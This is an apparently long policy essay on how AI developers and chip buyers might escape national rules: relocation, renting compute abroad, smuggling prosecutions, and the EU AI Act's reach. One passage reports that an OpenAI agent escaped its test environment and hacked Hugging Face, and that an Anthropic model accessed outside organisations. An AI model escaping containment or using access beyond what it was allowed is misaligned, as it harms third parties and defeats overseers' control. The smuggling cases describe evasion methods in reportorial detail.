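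With only a copy of the weights, the company could sell access to its existing model if it found chips to run it on, but it would need far more chips to train the next one and stay at the frontier. So the gap in the law matters more to a government that wants to stop a dangerous model from spreading than to one that wants to keep a developer at home.

A company could also move its headquarters to Europe and continue to rent chips in Texas. Redwood answers that the government could still act through the cloud provider, which is a good objection if the company wants to be independent of Washington. A company that only wants to escape a particular rule might, by moving its headquarters, avoid a duty on developers based in the United States, but not a duty on anyone who trains a large model there. Congress could also close the loophole once a company had used it.

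Gradual moves are harder to rule out. A fast-growing developer could put its new chips abroad, and each new data centre would look like ordinary expansion. The US government has encouraged some expansion of this kind in the Gulf. It has also allowed some chip sales to China and has not stopped Mistral, a French developer, from recruiting researchers from American companies. A Biden administration rule would have required companies to keep at least half of their compute in the United States, but the government has since rescinded it.

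Redwood expects gradual moves to provoke a backlash too, and distinguishes them from chip exports, which bring profits and jobs to American companies. That distinction is persuasive for a complete departure but less so for an American-owned data centre in Norway. A developer could probably shift much of its computing abroad without a confrontation. To escape American control, however, it would eventually have to move the parent company and replace its American banks, cloud providers and chip suppliers. Those steps would be much harder to pass off as routine, and the government could still act at that point.

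### Anthropic, the Pentagon and London

In early 2026, Anthropic had a reason to consider leaving the United States. It refused to let the US military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk", and seemed to threaten to bar the Pentagon's suppliers from doing any business with it. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) describes such a ban as potentially fatal to a company that depends on Amazon's cloud and Nvidia's chips. Both firms would have had to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

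The government applied the label in March and cancelled Anthropic's $200 million contract, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The effect was smaller than Hegseth's threat had suggested. Microsoft said customers could keep using Anthropic's models outside defence projects. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the label narrow and promised to challenge it in American courts.

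Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, wrote to Amodei that the city could offer a "stable, proportionate and pro-innovation environment". City AM's headline was *Sadiq Khan invites Anthropic to move to London*, but Khan wrote of helping Anthropic to "expand operations further" in a city where it was already present. A larger London office would have brought jobs and prestige to Britain without taking Anthropic out of American jurisdiction. A mayor could not replace the company's American cloud providers or protect it from US export controls, and Britain had too few data centres to host a frontier developer. Three months later, the US government showed that it still had control over Anthropic's models.

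### The June 2026 cut-off

On Friday 12 June 2026, the US government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful models. Al Carns, a British MP, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the United Kingdom had suddenly lost access to one of them, Fable 5. According to Nolan, this was the first time the US government had effectively used what some called a "kill switch" for American AI abroad.

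Nolan's article, published four days later, does not identify the legal authority for the action, so it is hard to know how far the episode supports Redwood's argument. An order under IEEPA would show the government using one of the powers Redwood describes. If Anthropic complied with an informal demand, the episode would be stronger evidence of political pressure than of legal power. In either case, the government was willing to interrupt the business of a leading American company and anger allies at short notice, which makes Redwood's prediction about political will more plausible.

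The action also shows that a developer's foreign revenue can depend on its home government even if the company never moves. This gives developers another reason to want independence from Washington and foreign governments a reason to help them. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, called for the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Nine days before the cut-off, the European Commission had proposed a technology package with a target of €422 billion in investment over a decade, but the Commission had not settled how to pay for it. The package's strong standard for European control would apply to only about 10% of cloud contracts.

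Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan that unilateral control might increase American leverage in the short term but encourage allies to depend less on American AI later. If those allies succeed, a future developer could find chips, customers and finance outside the United States more easily than in 2026. That would weaken Redwood's argument, although the United States would still have influence over chip manufacturing.

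### Threatening to leave

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. Within days he said it had no plans to leave. The threat was to stop serving Europeans, not to move the company, and OpenAI would have lost a large market by carrying it out.

Later warnings have focused more on where companies will build and train. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri collects several in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that American developers might have to relocate overseas if the country did not meet their energy needs, and that authoritarian regimes were already courting them. OpenAI told a British consultation on copyright that investment and talent would go to places whose rules encourage AI development. Tech Nation, which represents British start-ups, reported that 43%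 of the founders it surveyed were actively considering moving their headquarters out of the country. Answering a survey doesn't commit founders to moving, but small software companies have less to move than OpenAI, so some of those founders could well mean it.

The industry has a reasonable case that rules can drive business away. Compliance takes money and staff, and a delay of a few months matters when competitors improve their models every few months. Researchers and investors can choose between countries. The costs can also be heavier for some companies than for others. Abiri cites research finding that the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and was especially hard on small banks.

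Abiri replies that governments are making a "Regulation Sacrifice", in which each gives up safety rules for fear that a rival will get ahead, the rival does the same, and all of them end up less safe. The sacrifice would be worthwhile only if rules slowed developers substantially and the lead gained by dropping them lasted. Abiri doubts both. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one on a popular ranking fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. China also has its own binding rules, which delayed Baidu's chatbot by about six months. Abiri cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who attributes Europe's weakness in technology mainly to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy law, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets.

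Some of Abiri's evidence that regulation helps companies is less convincing. Firms that completed testing in the British financial regulator's "sandbox", a supervised trial scheme, attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, but they may have been more promising from the start. Abiri also cites an investor survey to show demand for clear rules, but it concerned digital assets such as cryptocurrencies, not AI. The evidence supports the narrower claim that well-designed rules often cost companies too little to make them move.

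Short-lived leads also make a developer's threat to leave less credible. If competitors can catch up within about a year, a developer that spends that year replacing its data centres and suppliers may no longer be at the frontier when it finishes. Leaving the United States would therefore badly damage an American developer, and the government could probably prevent it. A threat to build the next data centre in another country is more credible, because the company can carry it out without leaving. Governments do worry about losing investment. British ministers delayed a comprehensive AI bill partly because they feared that strict rules would deter investors.

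American states have less power than the federal government to stop a company from moving. California cannot impose export controls or freeze a company's foreign transactions, and a developer can move its headquarters to Texas without permission. The state's best protection is to base its rules on something other than the location of a company's headquarters, such as sales to Californians.

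## Getting chips and computing power through third countries

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to send its most advanced AI chips to China. A Chinese developer can get round this by renting chips that stay in a data centre in a third country, or by getting chips through diversion. Renting was comparable to tax avoidance because it was generally lawful until November 2026, although the US government now disputes whether some earlier rentals were lawful. Diversion is a crime under US law, comparable to tax evasion.

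### Renting chips that stay abroad

Suppose a developer in Shanghai wants 2,000 advanced Nvidia chips. A Malaysian company buys them, installs them in a data centre near Kuala Lumpur and rents them to the developer. Engineers in Shanghai send their code and data over the network, train a model and download the weights, so the developer gets the same model it would have trained on its own chips. Before November 2026, nobody needed an American licence to ship the chips to such a company. No chip enters China, and the chip designer, the server maker and the owner of the building can all know who the customer is without breaking the law.

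Renting chips in another country resembles paying a royalty to a subsidiary in Bermuda, because it moves the benefit of an asset without moving the asset. But a renter's access is less secure than an owner's. The November 2026 rule gave data centres that already served the customers it covers 90 days to obtain licences, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). A developer with its own chips in Shanghai could have kept using them.

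Renting computing power leaves no customs record, so trade data do not show how much of it Chinese companies use. Epoch AI's estimates set a limit, since third countries have only about 18% of the AI compute added since 2022, compared with China's 10%. As an illustration, renting a fifth of the compute in third countries would give Chinese companies another 3.6% of the world total, more than a third of what China has at home, and renting half would nearly double their supply. These possible gains explain why Washington came to treat renting as a serious gap in its controls.

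Some suppliers are hard to assign to either route. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) summarises a CBS News investigation which found that some Chinese-owned companies based in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to other companies in Southeast Asia. A lease might be part of an ordinary cloud business, while a sale might be the first step in sending the chips to China. The company that first sold the chips in the United States would have seen the same domestic order in either case.

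### The Megaspeed inquiry

Investigators face this uncertainty with Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that was a customer of Nvidia. A company like this can lawfully rent its chips to Chinese customers, so having such customers does not prove wrongdoing. Investigators need to find out whether the chips are still where they should be.

The US Commerce Department opened an inquiry in 2024 after identifying a possible diversion, EconoTimes reports. It asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. American agents visited a site in Singapore with local police that month, and the Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. Given the timing, Nvidia may have acted because of the request for records, but the dates alone do not establish what it knew earlier.

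Malaysia is investigating whether hardware that a Megaspeed subsidiary brought into the country has since left it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Megaspeed has announced an audit to account for all its restricted chips. Senior US House Democrats have asked whether Nvidia contacted the investigators and whether anyone halted the Commerce Department's inquiry. In its public statement on the case, the Justice Department did not allege wrongdoing by Nvidia or Commerce officials.

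### How many chips smugglers move

The think tank CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because successful smugglers leave few records. Prosecutions provide firmer numbers, but they cover only the smuggling that authorities detected.

| Case | Size | Legal position |
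|---|---|---|
| Houston: Hao Global | At least $160 million of chips exported or nearly exported, 2024–25 | Owner and company pleaded guilty; two other men pleaded not guilty |
| Tampa: Janford Realtor | 400 chips exported; two more shipments stopped | Four people charged in November 2025 |
| New York: Super Micro | $2.5 billion of servers bought; at least $510 million allegedly diverted in about three weeks | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, one man at large |
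| Los Angeles: Earthmade Computer | More than $300 million of servers, 2023–24 | Owner charged in October 2026 |
| Taiwan: Keelung | 74 servers allegedly sent to China | Nine people charged in August 2026 |
| Singapore | 917 servers | Another executive charged by November 2026 |
| Malaysia | 102 servers seized in June and October 2026 | Under investigation |

The independent analyst Lennart Heim told The Wire China that frontier developers need clusters of 100,000 or even a million chips. The Houston group set out to buy about 7,000, or 7% of the smaller figure. The Super Micro case is much larger, but prosecutors give its size in dollars. Malaysian customs valued 30 seized servers at $12.2 million, or about $407,000 each. If servers in the Super Micro case cost the same and held eight chips each, $2.5 billion would have bought roughly 49,000 chips, and the $510 million that prosecutors say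 went to China in spring 2025 would have bought about 10,000.

So even the largest known case probably involved fewer chips than one frontier cluster, though some of them were newer and more powerful than those in Houston. The 140,000 chips in the CNAS estimate would be enough for such a cluster if one buyer had them all, but they are split among many buyers. Together they would equal only about 8% of the 1.7 million H100 equivalents that OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

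An Nvidia spokesperson told The Wire China that building data centres from smuggled parts is a "nonstarter, both technically and economically", partly because Nvidia does not repair restricted products. Nvidia has an interest in playing down the trade. Reuters quoted an unnamed senior US official as saying that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, may have trained a model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which it could not legally buy. If so, restricted chips have already helped a developer near the frontier, but the claim rests on that one official. Heim thinks smaller quantities of smuggled chips could go to research institutes or military users, who generally run simulations on smaller clusters. Nvidia replies that China has more than enough chips of its own for military purposes.

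American policy also changes what is worth smuggling. President Trump said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China, on the same day that the Justice Department announced the Houston case, in which many of the smuggled chips were H200s. By November 2026 the US had approved more than 879,000 AI chips for China, according to an EconoTimes headline citing US records. That is several times the CNAS estimate of the number smuggled in 2024. Some of the approved chips may not have arrived, but smugglers now have more reason to concentrate on models that customers cannot buy legally.

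### Houston: a shell company and its suppliers

Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. The $160 million in chips cited in that case includes attempted exports. Fox's *Criminal Complaint* (2025), a sworn statement by a Commerce Department agent, puts the company's purchases at $60 million or more, and agents intercepted part of one order in Atlanta. The chips that reached China may therefore have been worth considerably less than $160 million.

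KEDT (2025) reports that the US attorney in Houston described Hao Global as a shell company with virtually no assets or resources. It received more than $50 million from China. Hsu used the company to order chips from Lenovo, a computer maker with headquarters in Beijing and North Carolina. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance staff that the first batch was for an American user and a later one for an AI company in Thailand. Lenovo says this was a standard domestic sale to a customer who lied, and nothing in the court documents suggests that it took part in the scheme.

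Lenovo could still have asked how a company with almost no assets would pay for thousands of chips or use them. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, who studies chip smuggling, asked whether Lenovo should have checked more carefully. Nobody has shown publicly what Lenovo's staff asked, so it is hard to say whether the company was negligent or was fooled by good forgeries.

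The firms that handled the goods had other clues. A logistics company in the New York area stored pallets for a Chinese logistics firm. According to Fox, the orders lacked the description of contents that such paperwork normally includes. The company's representative had also seen visitors open the boxes and had noticed Nvidia's name on the contents, and later gave agents an interview and photographs. A New York shipping company sent goods abroad under a false description, on instructions from someone in Hong Kong. The official exporter was a Colorado company whose address the shipping company could have checked. When agents visited it, they found a shared office where nobody had heard of the exporter.

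Prosecutors allege that Fanyue Gong, who owned a New York technology company, organised the workers who disguised the chips. In May 2025 agents removed about $30 million of equipment from a New Jersey warehouse. The smugglers thought an undercover agent had stolen it and paid $1 million to get it back. Benlin Yuan, co-chief executive of the American subsidiary of a Chinese data-centre company, allegedly sent employees to inspect the goods before the payment. The Wire China reports that Gong and Yuan pleaded not guilty.

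After the equipment disappeared, another Colorado company sent the warehouse owner a legal letter claiming the goods, and one of the alleged conspirators told the undercover agent that "his lawyer" had sent it. A man who said he was the company's attorney later stood outside the building where the inspection took place. His business card gave the name of a Chinese law firm. An attorney in that position might have known about the smuggling, or might have believed a client who claimed to own the goods.

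### Super Micro: when the checks come from the seller

The Super Micro case is more troubling than the Houston case because the server maker did make checks. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to send Super Micro's servers to China, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Wally Liaw was a co-founder and board member who ran business development, Steven Chang managed the Taiwan office, and Willy Sun was an outside broker. They allegedly had a Southeast Asian company, called "Company-1" in the indictment, order servers as if for its own use and then pass them on to buyers in China.

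As Company-1's orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and started audits, according to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Prosecutors say Liaw and Chang worked to lift the holds, and that Chang also arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases for data-centre space that Company-1 did not have. In August 2025 the compliance team counted 2,107 servers in a warehouse, but prosecutors say these were non-working copies and the real servers had already gone to China. One auditor was away during the count, at entertainment that Company-1 had paid for, according to KEYT's report on the indictment.

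The US Commerce Department then carried out its own inspection in December 2025. Sun allegedly answered questions while posing as an assistant at a law firm representing the buyer, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). If so, Sun used the legal profession's reputation without needing a lawyer's help.

By the prosecutors' account, the auditors' main mistake was to rely on the buyer, Company-1, for evidence about itself, including the leases and the warehouse. The auditors could have asked the supposed landlord whether the leases were real and tested whether the servers worked. Some Super Micro executives also profited from sales and were senior enough to pressure the people reviewing them.

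Super Micro is not a defendant. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, says that the three men deceived the company, and its independent directors have started an investigation. A court filing revealed in October 2026 that Sun had pleaded guilty to four counts (AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026)). He must testify if prosecutors ask. The plea makes it much more likely that servers went to China as alleged, but it does not show what Liaw knew. Liaw pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Chang remains at large in Taiwan.

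Citing unnamed sources, Bloomberg identified Company-1 as OBON, a Bangkok firm central to Thailand's national AI programme, and reported that the Chinese technology company Alibaba was one of several final customers (The Star, *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand*, 2026). US authorities have not publicly accused either company, according to Quartz (2026). Alibaba says it has no business relationship with OBON, Super Micro or the brokers, and that it has never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres. If Bloomberg is right about OBON, Company-1 was a far more convincing customer than Hao Global, because a national AI programme has an obvious use for thousands of servers.

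### Tampa and Los Angeles

Prosecutors say that Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa, never took part in a property deal, and that its owners used it to buy AI chips and send them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) lists four defendants and more than $3.89 million in payments from China. The charges against all four include smuggling, conspiracy to break export law and conspiracy to launder money. Officials stopped two further shipments, of ten supercomputers and 50 H200 chips.

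The US attorney asked "what in heaven's name" a realty company was doing with such exports, according to FOX 13's *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China*. A supplier or shipping firm could have asked the same question, but one of the four defendants, Brian Raymond, ran an Alabama electronics company that allegedly supplied the chips knowing where they would go. A seller who is part of the scheme has no reason to question the buyer, so a check by the original manufacturer on its resellers might have been more useful. Raymond also consulted for the technology company Corvex, which told Fortune (2025) that it had no part in the alleged scheme and had withdrawn a job offer to him.

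The Los Angeles case is newer and less detailed. On 1 October 2026, agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a technology company in the San Gabriel Valley, on a three-count indictment for smuggling servers worth more than $300 million, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026). CNA's *US arrests man over alleged smuggling* (2026) names the company as Earthmade Computer. Lui allegedly used false paperwork and sent the servers through third countries. An FBI official said that Lui had sold the technology to the Chinese government, but no court has tested this allegation yet.

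Freight companies may notice nothing wrong with such shipments. In a Los Angeles case that EconoTimes describes, the papers listed Malaysia or Singapore as the destination and looked valid when the goods left, because neither destination required a licence at the time. To discover the problem, a freight company would have had to question the buyer's business or find out what happened to the goods after delivery.

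### Enforcement in the transit countries

Singapore declined to protect Manus from China, but it has brought its own prosecutions over chips. Tom's Hardware reports that by November 2026 Singapore had charged another executive, a Chinese national, over questionable purchases of 917 servers that may contain Nvidia chips. In August, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, charged nine people and alleged that 74 of 130 advanced servers had entered China.

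Malaysia began to require permits for exporting or transshipping American AI chips in 2025, under pressure from the United States. In October 2026 its customs officers seized 30 servers in the free trade zone at the country's main airport, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). The paperwork described the shipment as electrical components. Customs officers believe the same syndicate was behind five smuggling attempts, including one in June in which they seized 72 servers. Officials have called in a Malaysian firm that facilitated the October shipment, but have not named the final destination or said whether the firm knew what it was handling.

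These governments have a reason to cooperate that tax havens often lack. Their countries earn little from each shipment of servers smuggled through them, while their own data centres depend on the same American chips. The US government can make those chips harder to get, and in November 2026 it did so for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, citing the risk of diversion.

### The intermediaries compared with offshore professions

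The people and firms in these cases range from complicit to unwitting, as do the professionals who help clients hide wealth offshore. Some do almost the same job as those professionals, but others have no real counterpart among them.

| Role in the chip trade | What it knew or could have noticed | Nearest offshore role |
|---|---|---|
| Front company, such as Hao Global or Janford | Hsu admitted knowing; Janford's owners allegedly knew | Shell company |
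| Pass-through buyer, such as Company-1 | Executives allegedly helped to prepare false records | Nominee |
| Reseller, such as Raymond's company | Allegedly knew the chips were for China | None |
| Server maker, such as Lenovo or Super Micro | Could compare an order with the customer's money and premises | Bank that checks a new customer |
| Freight or warehouse firm | Could notice missing descriptions, and sometimes the goods themselves | None |
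| Data-centre landlord | Could confirm or deny that the buyer rents space | Provider of a virtual office |
| Auditor | Could test the servers and check the leases independently | Accountant |
| Lawyer | May have heard only the client's version | Lawyer |
| Bank | Could notice large sums from China reaching a company with few assets | Bank |

Front companies are the closest match, but Hao Global and the French builder's shell company hid different facts. The builder wanted to conceal who owned the money. Hsu openly owned Hao Global, but Lenovo did not know who would end up with the chips. A register of beneficial owners would have helped Lenovo little, because it would only have confirmed that Hsu owned the company.

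Ownership may matter more later in the chain. One of the Houston group's customers was Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company that one person owns on paper. The Wire China found signs that Shengda, a company in Shenzhen, controlled it. Fortune Global's website registration listed a Shengda e-mail address, and a supplier's regulatory filings described Fortune Global as Shengda's subsidiary. A seller dealing directly with Fortune Global would have needed to know who controlled it.

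Banks play the same role in both trades, because the smugglers needed accounts just as the builder did. Payments for the $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers passed through financial institutions in New York. A bank could have noticed that Hao Global, a small Texas company, was receiving tens of millions of dollars from China, but it would not necessarily have known that the company was buying restricted chips. Lenovo knew what Hao Global was buying but may not have known where the money came from. Either would have had more reason for suspicion if it had also had the other's information.

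Lawyers matter much less in diversion than in offshore finance, because no legal opinion can make it lawful to send a restricted chip to China without a licence. In the Houston and Super Micro cases, lawyers or people posing as their staff mainly appeared when the smugglers had to recover goods or answer officials. Chip smuggling also has no obvious equivalent of the long-trusted wealth manager. Grunewald believes that many smugglers are opportunists, such as traders with a legitimate business who discover how profitable reselling chips is. They are probably about as easy to replace as the company agents who took over Mossack Fonseca's clients.

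Checks could do most at the companies that make and move servers, which have no close offshore counterpart. Advanced chips pass through a limited number of server makers, so a smuggler refused by one large maker has fewer alternatives than a client refused by one company agent. Servers are also physical goods, so warehouse workers can come across them in a way they can't come across a trust deed or a royalty payment. The New Jersey investigation began when agents received information about pallets in a warehouse. However, server makers earn money from the sales they are supposed to question, as banks and company agents do.

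Renting computing power involves fewer people, and usually nobody has to misdescribe a shipment or mislead an auditor. A Chinese developer needs a cloud company with chips and perhaps a lawyer to confirm that the contract is legal, which is largely the same role lawyers play in offshore arrangements. The most important fact is where the customer's ultimate parent company is located. The cloud company can find this out by asking, but before November 2026 it often had no legal reason to turn the customer away.

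## Offering AI services from a permissive country

A Chinese developer can train its model in Malaysia, but its customers stay where they are. If the EU regulates what companies may offer to people in Germany, those rules still apply to a provider that moves its office, servers or engineers to Dubai. The provider has to obey them, give up its German customers, or break them and hope that no authority can reach it. Large AI companies have mostly obeyed or held products back, while some small operators have broken the rules and avoided punishment.

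### The Brussels effect

EU rules often change what companies sell in countries that never adopted those rules. *The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) named this pattern. *Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014), a shorter version of the same argument, sets out five conditions. The market must be large. The government must be able to enforce its rules and must want strict ones. The rules must apply to something that cannot easily move, and companies must find it cheaper to make one version of a product than several.

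Market size matters because a company has reason to comply with a rule when leaving the market would cost it more. American carmakers sold almost no cars in Europe, so an EU rule on recycling old vehicles barely affected them, while Korean and Japanese manufacturers with many European customers adapted. OpenAI and Google resemble the Korean and Japanese carmakers because they sell to many Europeans. A Chinese developer that earns its money at home and gives its models away is more like the American carmakers.

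The EU's capacity to enforce AI rules is weaker than its powers suggest. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before those powers took effect. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer point out in *Global AI Governance* that the office's planned budget was €46.5 million, while the UK's AI Safety Institute had €116 million and no comparable law to enforce. The EU has also become less committed to strict rules, postponing some of the AI Act's main duties in 2026.

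Consumers meet the fourth condition because they rarely emigrate to escape a product rule. Bradford contrasts them with capital, and cites a company's place of incorporation and a ship's flag as things that move easily. Bradford also wrote that companies had not fled high corporate taxes in large numbers. The estimates by Tørsløv and colleagues count against that remark for booked profits, but they fit the broader distinction between consumers and capital, because companies moved their profits without their customers moving.

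In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) applied these ideas to the draft AI Act three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In their account, a company decides whether to stay in the EU and, if it stays, whether to sell its EU-compliant product elsewhere too.

Suppose a developer earns $1 billion a year in Europe after its ordinary costs, and compliance would cost $200 million a year. It would stay, because it would still earn $800 million. Making a separate version for the rest of the world, without the European safeguards, would cost another $150 million a year. If selling the European version everywhere reduced its sales by only $50 million, the developer would make a single version, and people in Brazil would get the European safeguards too. If customers outside Europe disliked the safeguards enough to reduce sales by $400 million, the developer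 would make two versions.

Siegmann and Anderljung expected EU rules to spread abroad for medical devices and some software for managing workers, but less for credit scoring, where markets are more regional. They expected little spread from bans, or from duties to tell people they are talking to a machine, because a company can add a label for Europeans alone. Rules for general-purpose models might or might not spread. If compliance required changes early in development, a company that wanted a different version outside the EU would have to maintain two models in parallel, which is expensive.

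The Act's eventual duties on frontier models mostly encourage developers to offer a single version worldwide, because a developer that has evaluated and documented a model for the AI Office has little reason to train another one for everyone else. But the rules can prevent escape even if they do not spread beyond Europe. A company that sells a safer version in Europe and a cheaper one in Brazil still has to follow the rule in Europe.

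Customers in smaller countries are also unlikely to move abroad, but these countries have less leverage over foreign developers. Hacker and colleagues argue that these countries can regulate the local businesses that adapt and use AI, which are numerous and within reach of local courts. A foreign developer of general-purpose models could more easily ignore such a country's rules or leave its market. Hacker and colleagues recommend that these countries work together on international technical standards.

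### How far the EU AI Act reaches

Under Article 2, the EU AI Act covers any provider that places an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established. A developer that trained its model in Texas would be covered if it sold the model to a customer in Lisbon.

The Act's clause on foreign systems whose output is used in the EU closes a loophole. Without it, a German bank could send loan applications to a firm in Serbia, which would score them with AI and send back only the scores. The system would never enter the EU. The clause would also cover Nussbaum's election firm if the neighbouring country were a member state, since the text the firm generated would be used there.

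The EU AI Act is less clear on how much a provider must know about where its output will go. *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope part 2* (2024), which is based on a near-final text, points out that the introductory recital refers to output "intended to be used" in the EU, while the binding article refers to output that "is used" there. If an American consultancy wrote an AI-assisted report for a client in Chicago, and the client forwarded it to Berlin, the article's wording could cover the consultancy but the recital's would not. Courts may use the recital to narrow the article, but a company cannot count on that.

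Laws that cover foreign companies are of little use if those companies don't respond to regulators. Before selling a general-purpose model in the EU, a foreign provider must therefore appoint an authorised representative there, who keeps the technical documents and deals with the AI Office. If the representative believes that the provider is breaking the law, it must end the arrangement and tell the office why. The representative is supposed to make the provider easier to trace, unlike a nominee director. Open-weight models under a free licence are exempt unless they are powerful enough to pose "systemic risk".

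The Act's copyright duties come close to regulating how models are trained abroad. Every provider of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, as the Greek copyright body OPI explains. The policy must respect rights holders' opt-outs from text and data mining under EU law. A recital adds that this applies wherever the training took place, so that no provider gains an advantage from lower copyright standards abroad. But the recital is not binding in itself, and a developer could argue that EU copyright law does not govern copying in Texas.

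Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A developer could therefore build and experiment with a dangerous model in Texas without coming under most of the Act. Rules tied to a market protect customers well, but their main weakness is that they do much less about an accident or theft in a foreign laboratory before anything goes on sale.

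### Delays and the first enforcement

Besides postponing the rules on stand-alone high-risk systems, the 2026 amendment delayed those for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, until 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. In *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment*, Paech warns that such delays let products and business practices become entrenched and harder to undo, particularly as the EU exempts some systems that companies deploy before the deadline.

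National authorities, which will enforce many of the high-risk rules, were also late. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission about their contact points for market surveillance, although the deadline was August 2025. The figure comes from a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office expected providers to have appointed a representative by then. Mätzler's firm sells representative services, so it benefits from this expectation, but it also sees the requests first-hand.

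OpenAI and Anthropic then became the first test of the office's reach. During the summer, an OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations. Euronews reported that the office found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and demanded more, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesman had said in September that the EU could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases.

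*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) notes that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. The companies have an obvious argument, because the Act excludes testing before release. The Commission could answer that a model attacking real organisations is no longer in a laboratory, or that the companies had already sold the models involved in Europe.

*EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the office might open formal cases that month or in January. The maximum fine for breaking the rules on general-purpose models is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). A developer with €20 billion in revenue could therefore be fined up to €600 million. OpenAI and Anthropic both do enough business in Europe to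 have a strong reason to pay, but the office has yet to show that it will impose such a fine.

### State laws and developers based elsewhere

American states also regulate developers in other states. California's SB 53 applies its computing-power threshold wherever a developer has its headquarters. New York's RAISE Act covers frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state. Texas's AI law, in effect since January 2026, covers anyone who does business in the state or whose product or service Texans use. Moving from San Francisco to Austin would therefore not help a developer avoid California's law, and the Texas law would still apply to it.

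The US Constitution limits a state's power over companies based elsewhere. A state's courts can hear a case against a company only if the company has some connection with the state, and the state may not discriminate against businesses from other states. But in 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though farmers in other states produce nearly all the pork that Californians eat. The Court refused to strike the law down merely because it affected farming elsewhere. California could use the same reasoning to defend rules on models that companies train in Texas and sell to Californians. A developer with no Californian customers would have a better case against such rules, but it would give up one of the world's richest markets. State AI laws are at greater risk from a federal override than from developers relocating.

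### Withholding products instead of moving

Large companies that dislike a market's rules usually delay launching products there. Google opened its Bard chatbot to 180 countries and territories in May 2023 but left out the EU, which it added two months later. Apple announced in June 2024 that it would delay its Apple Intelligence features in the EU, blaming the bloc's competition rules for large digital platforms. The features reached European iPhones in spring 2025. OpenAI released its Sora video generator in December 2024, but not in the EU or the United Kingdom until the end of February 2025. It also left out the EU, Switzerland and the United Kingdom when it introduced ChatGPT Health in January 2026.

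These delays are evidence that rules impose burdens, including a longer wait for Europeans. But they are closer to regulatory flight than to escape, and most of the products arrived within a year. The companies' explanations also may not be fully reliable, since a firm may release a product in stages because it lacks computing power or translations, and a firm lobbying against a law has reason to blame it. Privacy and competition rules seem to have caused more of the early delays than the AI Act, most of which did not yet apply.

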